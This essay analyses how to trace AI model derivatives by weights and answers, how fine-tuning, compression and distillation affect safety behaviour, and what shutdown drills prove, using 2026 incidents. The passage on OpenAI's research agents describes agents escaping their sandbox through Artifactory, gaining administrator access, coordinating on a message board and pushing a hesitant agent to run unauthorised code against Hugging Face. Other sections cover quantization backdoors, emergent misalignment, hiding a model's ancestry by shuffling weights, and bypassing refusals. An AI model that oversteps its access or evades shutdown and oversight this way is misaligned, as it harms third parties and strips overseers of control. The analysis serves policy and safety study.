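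Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most derivatives. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report. That increase is roughly consistent with the daily rate. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000, which may include versions on other sites or versions whose uploaders did not name Qwen.

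Nobody knows how many derivatives go unrecorded. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier study by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent. Some of those models have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch, so the share of unrecorded derivatives must be lower.

A derivative can lose information about its parent model even when the link between them is recorded. In data from Laufer and colleagues, a child model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's. The licence changed in 15 per cent of some 320,000 recorded parent–child pairs, usually to looser terms. Google's Gemma licence requires users to pass its terms on, but when the child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such requirement. Someone who downloads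 such a model may never learn that Google reserved a right to restrict its use, which makes the licence an even weaker way of stopping distant copies.

### Recognising a parent from its weights

If an uploader leaves the tag blank, an investigator can compare the model's weights with those of possible base models. This works because ordinary fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, whereas models trained separately start from different random weights and end up with unrelated ones.

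A common measure is cosine similarity. The investigator lists the weights of each model in the same order, as *a* and *b*, multiplies each pair and adds up the products, then divides by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of a Mistral model with the original and got 0.998. The same copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Tarn Lite would be just as easy to match to Tarn.

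The tool reads only about 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, sampled from fixed positions, and combines the cosine with three other signals, such as how widely the weights vary in each layer. In the paper's tests on 13 models whose publishers had documented their parents, it picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It also gave no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

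This is a good result on a small test, but zero errors in 107 trials is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3 per cent. If someone scanned three million models for relatives of Tarn, even a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 3,000 false accusations. The paper treats a false accusation as the worst failure, and its tool is set to withhold a verdict in doubtful cases.

#### Changes that hide the parent

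Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can shuffle the thousands of units in each layer and rearrange the next layer to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights are in different places, so comparing them position by position fails. An investigator can still look for a match in measures that ignore the order, such as the singular values of each weight matrix (numbers that describe how strongly it stretches its inputs). But published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust, and Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim to catch an adversary willing to retrain the model extensively.

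Changes not meant to hide a model's origin can also defeat identification. The makers of SOLAR-10.7B extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and the tool reported no match because the layers no longer lined up. Heavy fine-tuning also makes identification harder. *SELF* (2025) presents a fingerprint built from singular values and related quantities, and tests it on Llama 2 7B and six of its fine-tunes. The new method matched all six, but two versions of an older method missed some.

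A model's origin can also be traced through its internal activity. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the "refusal vector", roughly the difference in that activity between harmful and harmless requests. The method matched all 76 derivatives tested to the correct one of six base families, with the narrowest margins for merged models. However, the test always chose the closest known family, which is easier than deciding whether an unknown model belongs to any of them.

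#### Reading a recipe from a merge

Merging mostly amounts to averaging, so an investigator can sometimes work out the proportions. If *y* is a sample of the merged model's weights and *x₁*, *x₂* and so on are samples from the possible parents, the task is to find shares *α* that add up to 1 and satisfy

*y* ≈ *α₁x₁* + *α₂x₂* + …

For Tarn Mix, the answer should be about half Tarn and half Tarn Legal. Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on Monarch-7B and recovered shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The model's maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

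The method needs a list of candidate parents. When the authors left out a model's true parent, the calculation assigned shares to its grandparents instead. The result showed real ancestry but not how the model was made. If the start-up had never published Tarn Legal, an investigator could still trace Tarn Mix to Tarn but would not find the step in between. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), which infers whole family trees, explicitly assumes that no intermediate model is missing.

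The reported accuracy of these methods has a more general problem. Researchers need test models with known parents, and they often rely on the tags to find them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, treats an uploader's own statement as the most reliable evidence of a parent. People who hide a model's origin do not fill in the tag, so their models are largely missing from the tests.

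### Recognising a model from its answers

The start-up sells Tarn Legal as a service, so Alder can't see its weights and has to rely on its answers. Before release, Alder could plant a fingerprint by training Tarn to give an unusual reply to each of a thousand secret questions. It could then ask the suspect service some of those questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with up to 1,024 planted replies on six fingerprinted and 14 other public models. Ten questions were enough to separate the two groups fairly well, although a host could make the test less reliable by changing how its service picks words.

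Later changes to a model can erase planted replies. *EverTracer* (2025) compares several kinds of fingerprint after pruning, merging and further fine-tuning, and the success rate of an existing method fell to zero in some combinations. Alder also can't plant anything in a model it has already released.

The other option is to look for distinctive patterns already present in the model's answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a way to find questions that a model and its derivatives answer in the same characteristic way. At one setting, the method wrongly matched 9.3 per cent of unrelated models. A match with that error rate might justify a closer look at a suspicious service, but it would be poor grounds for a cloud company to cut off a customer.

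### Safety behaviour after a change

Finding out that Tarn Legal came from Tarn does not settle how it behaves, because the start-up's fine-tuning may have weakened Tarn's safety training.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. The same ten examples raised the share for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.3 to 50 per cent.

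Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, which is more troubling for a company like the start-up. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, it went from fulfilling 0.3 per cent of harmful requests to about 16 per cent, even though nobody had tried to remove its safeguards. Developers have since improved their safety training, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current models. Tamper-resistant weights were meant to fix this problem, but they have withstood only limited attacks.

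Narrow training can also change behaviour in areas that seem unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave answers such as advice to harm people about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect was weaker in most of the open-weight models they tried. There is no particular reason to expect training on contract drafting to have this effect on Tarn Legal, but Alder could not rule it out from its own tests of Tarn.

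Compression usually changes a model's behavior less. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues compared three leading models before and after compression. Storing each weight in four bits largely preserved their scores on safety, privacy, fairness and similar tests, but using three bits or removing half the weights did noticeable damage. So Tarn Lite probably behaves much like Tarn if its maker compressed it moderately and honestly. An uploader can also exploit the way compression rounds weights. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved normally at full precision but harmfully once a user compressed them.

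A merged model can inherit a fault from one of its parents. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that common merging methods passed on unsafe behaviour along with the intended skills. If the start-up's training had weakened Tarn Legal's refusals, Tarn Mix would probably refuse less often than Tarn, though how much less would be hard to predict without testing it.

### Stop instructions and stopped machines

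An operator might try to stop an agent by telling it to stop. Suppose Alder tests whether Tarn obeys this instruction, and it does in all 1,000 trials. Alder can then be about 95 per cent confident that Tarn disobeys less than 0.3 per cent of the time under the same conditions. This calculation assumes that the trials sample the behaviour Alder wants to know about. Tarn Legal has different weights, so the trials did not sample its behaviour, and the 0.3 per cent figure does not apply to it.

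The trials are still some evidence about derivatives, because a light fine-tune keeps most of its parent's habits. But obeying a stop instruction is a trained habit, like refusing a harmful request, and the studies of refusal show that training on something else can quickly weaken such a habit. If the start-up also trains Tarn Legal to finish long documents without giving up, the model could become less likely to stop halfway when told to. No published study seems to compare a model with its derivatives on this point, so the size of the loss is unknown.

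A machine-level stop avoids this uncertainty. If the start-up's host ends the process that runs Tarn Legal, the computation stops whether the model is obedient, badly trained or malicious. Tests of this mechanism on Tarn are also good evidence for Tarn Legal, provided both run on the same kind of system and neither can reach the controls or start copies elsewhere. An agent with permission to manage its own servers may be able to do one or both, even if its parent model could not.

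### How distillation leaves the weights behind

Heron differs from the rest of the family because its maker never had Tarn's weights. The former customer would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. Write or collect several hundred thousand questions, mostly about the tasks Heron should do well.
2. Send them to Alder's service and save Tarn's answers.
3. Throw out answers that are wrong, repetitive or unusable.
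4. Choose a starting model for Heron, either one with random weights or, more often, an open-weight model from another developer.
5. Train Heron to predict Tarn's answers, one word or fragment at a time.
6. Test Heron, find its weak points and go back to Alder's service for more answers.

Step 5 works like ordinary training. For each saved answer, the computer calculates how much probability Heron gave to each of Tarn's words, given the question *x* and the words before it. Training then adjusts Heron's weights to reduce the loss

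*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*)

where *yₜ* is the word in position *t* of Tarn's answer. If Tarn wrote "liable" and Heron gave that word a probability of 5 per cent, the word adds 3.0 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 20 per cent, it adds only 1.6.

Tarn's weights do not appear in this formula. They determined what Tarn wrote, but the customer received only the text, and many different sets of weights could produce similar text. Heron's weights therefore stay close to those of the model it started from, and an investigator who compared weights would find that model and miss Tarn. DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, for example, started from Qwen and Llama models, so a weight comparison would place them in those families. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation "invisible" to every method of this kind.

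Heron's answers might still resemble Tarn's in style or repeat its peculiar mistakes. These similarities are weaker evidence than matching weights, because models also learn from internet text, much of it written by other models. The best evidence is probably Alder's records of who asked for the answers.

Heron's safety behaviour depends on which of Tarn's answers Heron's maker collected. If nearly all the questions were about contracts, Tarn would have refused few of them, so Heron would have been trained on few refusals. Stop instructions would also be very rare in the saved text, so Heron would have had few examples of how to respond to them.

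### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's evidence about distillation came mainly from its own records. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence" from network addresses, account data, usage patterns and information from industry partners. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek and others in a memo to a congressional committee earlier that month.

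Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax's alleged campaign, 3.4 million to Moonshot's and 150,000 to DeepSeek's. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its own smaller R1 models. MiniMax's alleged total would be ample for training a student model, while DeepSeek's might be enough to improve a few skills.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* describes how resellers allegedly spread requests over large pools of accounts, including one of more than 20,000, and mixed those requests with ordinary traffic. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release.

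In an advisory of September 8, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, and Anthropic separately named seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, more than nine times the total Anthropic gave in February.

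These figures come from Anthropic, which made the accusations. The Tech Portal and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) carried no reply from the three companies accused in February. Semafor also notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI, so it has a policy interest in the accusations as well as a commercial one. Its logs are good evidence that somebody sent many repetitive requests, but weaker evidence of who was behind the resellers, and we can't tell from them how much the answers improved any particular model. EconoTimes similarly notes that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI in general depends on distillation.

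Anthropic also argued that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the original. This is plausible for the same reason that Heron would see few refusals, but it is a prediction, and testing the models would be a better guide.

One of the alleged methods ClawBeat lists is companies silently passing their customers' requests to Claude. Such a service stops giving Claude's answers as soon as Anthropic cuts it off, but a student model trained on the saved answers keeps working.

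### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, although cats never appear in the fine-tuning data.

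In the original experiments with owls, the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that earlier training had made broadly harmful. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers nearly 10 per cent of the time.

Cloud and colleagues generally found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model or from closely related ones. Their mathematical argument for this is that if two models have the same starting weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. The step has no such tendency if the starting weights differ.

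*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that researchers have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The paper argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only an adapter. If so, a developer who trained all of the student model's weights might not see it. The GPT results are harder to interpret because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

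The condition is mostly reassuring for Heron. If Heron started from another company's model, it probably learned from Tarn only what the saved answers contain. If the customer had started from Tarn's published weights, Heron might have picked up hidden traits too, but it would then also be a derivative of Tarn, and comparing the weights would reveal the connection. Harmful habits that are visible in the answers can still pass to any student model.

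### Copied weights or similar capability

A law or company promise that covers "versions" of Tarn has to define "version". The definition could depend on whether a model contains Tarn's weights, perhaps in altered form, or on whether it can do what Tarn can do. Suppose a regulator treats any model that scores at least 75 on a general test as equivalent to Tarn, which scores 80. The table adds a sixth model, Fell, which an unrelated company trained from scratch without using Tarn.

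| Model | Invented score | Does a rule based on copied weights cover it? | Does a rule based on capability cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Tarn Lite | 78 | Yes | Yes |
| Tarn Legal | 71 | Yes | No |
| Tarn Mix | 77 | Yes | Yes |
| Heron | 76 | No | Yes |
| Fell | 79 | No | Yes |

The rule based on weights does not cover Heron, and SB 1047's list of copies apparently would not have either. The rule also needs a cut-off, since a merge might contain only 5 per cent of Tarn, and long retraining gradually makes a fine-tune harder to match to its original. But an investigator with access to the files can usually apply the rule, and it never makes Alder responsible for a model that Alder had nothing to do with.

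The rule based on capability covers Heron and, for the same reason, Fell. Similar scores are common among models from different companies. 凤凰网 reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both solved 69 per cent of the tasks on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. The matching scores don't show that one model came from the other, or confirm Anthropic's accusation that both companies distilled Claude. The rule does not cover Tarn Legal, whose narrow training lowered its general score, even though it might still be dangerous in its own field.

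A legislature could instead base coverage on what the maker did, as the distillation clause in the 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act did. That would cover Heron and leave out Fell. The maker's conduct would be hard to prove, because the evidence is in Alder's access logs and the customer's training records, and a maker that bought its answers through a reseller might not appear under its own name in either.

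For a shutdown duty, copied weights seem the better test of whether a model is a version of Tarn. Counting Heron as a version would not give Alder a way to stop it. If Heron is dangerous, it is because of what it can do, and a rule based on capability makes more sense as a duty on whoever runs the model. Such a rule would treat Fell the same way as Heron, which is a fault only if the purpose is to trace models back to Alder.

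## What a passed shutdown test still shows

Alder held its shutdown test a month after it published Tarn's weights. The test shows only that on that day, under the conditions of the drill, the 500 copies on Alder's list stopped within four minutes and stayed off for a day. The claim that "Tarn can be shut down" is much broader and requires more assumptions. Each row of this table also depends on the assumptions in the rows above it.

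| Claim | What Alder has to assume |
|---|---|
| The 500 copies stopped within four minutes | The measurements are right |
| The same copies would stop again next month | The drill did not succeed by luck, and nothing important has changed since |
| Alder could stop every copy it holds | The list is complete, including copies that Alder's own researchers run |
| Alder would stop them in an emergency | Someone would notice the danger and give the order in time, and the model could not interfere |
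| Tarn can be shut down | Nobody else holds a copy |
| Stopping Tarn would remove the danger | No other model can do the same harm |

Alder can check some of these assumptions with more work, such as searching its network for forgotten copies or holding an unannounced drill at three in the morning. But it can't learn from any drill whether a stranger has the weights or what a competitor's model can do.

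### What one drill proves about the next

Luck matters more than it seems to when there are many copies. Suppose that each of *N* copies stops with probability *r* when ordered to, independently of the others. All of them stop with probability *r*^*N*, so the chance that at least one keeps running is

1 − *r*^*N*

With *r* = 0.999, this comes to about 63 per cent for *N* = 1,000 and 39 per cent for Alder's 500 copies. An operator who wanted a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 1,000 copies would need a mechanism that failed on only about one copy in 20,000.

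A single pass puts only a loose lower bound on *r*. If *r* were 0.994, all 500 copies would still stop in about one drill out of 20, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence Alder can rule out only values below 0.994. One passed drill is therefore compatible with a mechanism that leaves at least one copy running in about 19 drills out of 20.

Repeating the drill helps. If *k* drills in a row succeed completely, Alder can be 95 per cent confident that the next one will succeed with probability at least 0.05^(1/*k*). This lower bound is 5 per cent after one drill, 86 per cent after 20 and 95 per cent after 59. The calculation treats each drill as a single trial, so the copies need not fail independently, but the system must stay the same throughout, which is a lot to expect over 59 drills.

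Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, because they usually run the same software and depend on the same control system. Suppose 1,000 copies depend on one control server that fails 0.1 per cent of the time. An average of one copy survives each shutdown, as with independent copies, but now every copy stops 999 times in 1,000, and once in 1,000 none does. The chance that any copy survives drops from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the worst case is far worse, and Alder could run weekly drills for years without encountering it.

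AI agents can also spread a failure themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that used an improvised message board to tell one another about security holes. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If one copy in such a group found a way around a shutdown, the others might soon learn it too.

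The formula also holds only if *r* is the same for every copy. Once other people hold Tarn, the chance that every copy stops is *r₁* × *r₂* × … × *r_N*, and one thief who never complies makes the product zero. Even if each of the 20,000 people who downloaded Tarn had a 99 per cent chance of deleting it on request, the chance that all of them would is less than one in 10^87, and about 200 copies would probably remain.

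### Stopping most of the use and little of the risk

Even if Alder's own copies handle most of Tarn's tasks, shutting them down may stop little of the harmful use. Suppose people give Tarn a million tasks a day, and Alder's copies handle 950,000 of them. Alder screens requests and closes suspicious accounts, and only one in 100,000 of its tasks is harmful, or nine or ten a day. Nobody screens the other 50,000 tasks, which run on other people's copies, and one in 1,000 of those is harmful, or 50 a day. A shutdown would then stop 95 per cent of all use but only about 16 per cent of harmful use, and less if Alder's harmful users move to a public copy.

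These rates are invented, but people who want to do harm have a reason to prefer a copy that nobody watches. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that recent open-weight models showed little resistance when AISI tested them on hacking tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also helped with offensive hacking in a later test by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

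The proportions could reverse for a different danger, such as a large group of agents acting on their own. Alder's 500 copies may account for nearly all of that risk, because few other holders have the chips to run Tarn on that scale. A developer that cites a shutdown test as evidence of reduced risk therefore has to say which risk it means.

### How long a stop delays a capability

Suppose instead that Alder had never released Tarn's weights and nobody had stolen them. Stopping the service would stop every copy, but users could turn to another model with similar abilities. If that model is also hosted, a government can order its developer to stop it too. If it is open-weight, the capability is permanently available, so it matters how far open-weight models trail hosted ones.

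Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months. The average gap on Epoch's index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking skills. The leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

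AISI cautioned that the July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April. It treated the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also thought its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

A newer estimate of the lag is somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the longer estimate does not show that the gap has widened since July.

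Alder has to subtract the time since the hosted model's release from the open-weight lag to calculate how much delay a stop gains. If open-weight models match the hosted model *L* months after its release, and the developer stops it after *A* months, the stop keeps the capability scarce for about *L* − *A* months. With a lag of six months, a stop in the first week gains almost six months, while a stop in the fifth month gains one or two.

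The published lags may be too short for this purpose. They measure the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has just matched, but the best closed model may be well ahead of that one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months on another general index. Both scored about 51, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

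Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. If open-weight models keep following the older trend six or seven months behind, they will match Mythos Preview 13 or 14 months after April 2026, around the middle of 2027. This estimate is rough, and one unusually good open-weight release would make it wrong, but 13 or 14 months seems a better guess for Mythos Preview than four.

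A delay of this length is valuable if people use it. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare by fixing weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Some of this work is urgent. Epoch reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A substitute may also be inexpensive. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

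### Who stopped OpenAI's agents

A shutdown test is most useful to a developer that holds every copy of a new model. OpenAI was probably in that position in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran mainly on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI could in principle have listed every copy. But OpenAI stopped the agents only after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

OpenAI was testing the model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It had disabled the agents' internet access, but they reached the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and that staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 5, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents'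 credentials. It resumed the hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* follows Hugging Face's own reconstruction of the attack. The first recorded action was on July 9, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, and Hugging Face cut their access on July 13. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an AI research institute, later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, while about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files.

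Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI did not investigate its own alarm until July 19, when it began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. That was how OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

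About eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's decision to stop the runs. If the runs then stopped as quickly as Alder's copies, the shutdown itself took four minutes. An ordinary shutdown test measures only the shutdown itself, because it starts when somebody gives the order. A more useful drill would start with a suspicious event and measure how long staff took to notice it and decide whether to shut the system down.

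The agents had also changed conditions that a normal drill depends on. By July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters. OpenAI's account does not suggest that they tried to prevent a shutdown, but agents with that access might be able to block a shutdown order sent through the same cluster. Stopping the model also would not have undone what they had set up elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that they had created an "attack launchpad" in an unsecured application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

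If the research model's weights had been public, OpenAI could still have stopped its own runs. Hugging Face could have cut off the attackers just as quickly, since its defence did not depend on knowing who ran them. But OpenAI could not have stopped other people from using the model again. It quarantined the weights after the attack, which would have achieved very little if strangers had copies. Hugging Face might have faced the same model again, run by someone who meant to attack it.

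### The suspension of Fable 5

In the Fable 5 case, the developer quickly obeyed a government order. The US Commerce Department imposed the restriction, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access to them for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

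According to Anthropic, the directive was about access and did not order the company to delete weights or switch off particular machines. A shutdown test might therefore have measured the wrong thing. Anthropic needed a way to sort its users to apply the order narrowly. Without one, it had to stop access much more broadly than the government had demanded.

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also showed how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model that Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, attackers could still get at least these capabilities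 from other models while Fable was suspended.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The comparison also does not fully answer the government's concern, because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Someone who found a broader way past Fable's safeguards might have reached abilities that no other public model had. In that case, stopping Fable three days after release would have delayed public access to those abilities for most of the time open-weight models needed to catch up. Anthropic replied that nobody had found such a method despite thousands of hours of testing.

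On June 26 the government approved returning Mythos to a group of US organisations. Bove (2026) puts their number at more than 100 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls on Fable ended 18 days after it went offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

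The suspension would have achieved much less if Anthropic had published the weights on June 9. People would have had three days to download them, and copies of Microsoft's WizardLM-2 spread after only a few hours online. The order could have stopped further official downloads, but foreign users would have kept the copies they had. They could also have avoided the new filter, because it runs outside the model and anyone running a downloaded copy can leave it out. On the other hand, people with their own copies would not have lost the model over a disputed report.

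### The incentive to publish

A shutdown duty that covers only the copies a developer controls appears to reward developers for giving up control. Representative Ted Lieu has acknowledged that his AI Kill Switch Act leaves out open-weight models. In an August interview reproduced in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he called them "a difficult problem", because their developers can no longer fix them after release. Under such a law, a company that keeps its model on its own servers risks large fines if it cannot stop the model, while one that only publishes the weights has no shutdown duty, even though nobody can reverse the release.

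This argument is right about the difference in treatment but probably overstates the incentive. Alder would still have to be able to stop its own 500 copies after publishing the weights. To escape the duty, it would also have to close its service. Few companies above the federal bill's $500 million revenue threshold would give up the income from their service to avoid maintaining a stop command that they need for ordinary operations.

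The incentive is stronger for a company that makes little money from hosting, such as one that sells chips or advertising and publishes models to support that business. It would also grow if legislators used the same definition of control to impose expensive audits or broad liability. Extending the duty to downloaded copies would remove the incentive, but nobody could comply, so in practice it would ban publishing model weights.

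### Whether release rules should do the work

Many people who accept this conclude that the law should regulate release and require shutdown only for copies that someone can stop. SB 1047 took this approach by barring the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. AISI describes the risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible when models with dangerous capabilities are released with open weights, which supports this approach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders.

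Defenders of open weights answer that the same models protect people. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. AISI lists other benefits, such as keeping private data away from the model's provider and allowing safety research that needs the weights. A release rule that prevented all this to avoid a small risk would do more harm than good.

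A national release rule also binds only some developers. GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek's models all come from Chinese companies. If the United States barred Alder from publishing Tarn, a Chinese developer might publish a model of similar ability a few months later. The rule would still delay the capability, and the delay could be worthwhile for a model far ahead of its rivals. The delay becomes less valuable as open-weight models elsewhere catch up.

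Release rules also fail to address weights stolen before release and dangers that appear only once a model is in use. OpenAI's research model had not been released when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a release law would not have applied to it, but a stop duty covering internal copies could have. It seems better to have both kinds of rule, with the release decision mattering most for open models.

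### Protection against the off switch

Some people want copies of a model that no one can shut down because they distrust whoever controls the shutdown. The Fable case is a good example of what worries them. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that one narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Bove adds that the Defense Department had earlier designated the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation, but it explains why a company or its customers might worry about future orders.

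Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls a mandatory switch over an information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. The article compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch, which failed partly because of fears for free speech. A published model offers protection against such abuse. AISI, a government body, also counts it as a benefit that providers cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model that people depend on.

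But the protection covers everyone who holds the weights, including a criminal group. Legal limits on the switch avoid this drawback, and Anthropic itself accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. An administration might not respect that process in a dispute, so some independent fallback still makes sense.

If the government cut off the bank that uses Tarn, the bank could move its agents to an open-weight model a few months behind the newest one. That would be inconvenient, but its work could continue. Because the lag is short, a stop is less effective against attackers, but an unjustified stop also does less damage to everyone else. This supports keeping good open-weight models available more strongly than it supports publishing the most dangerous one.

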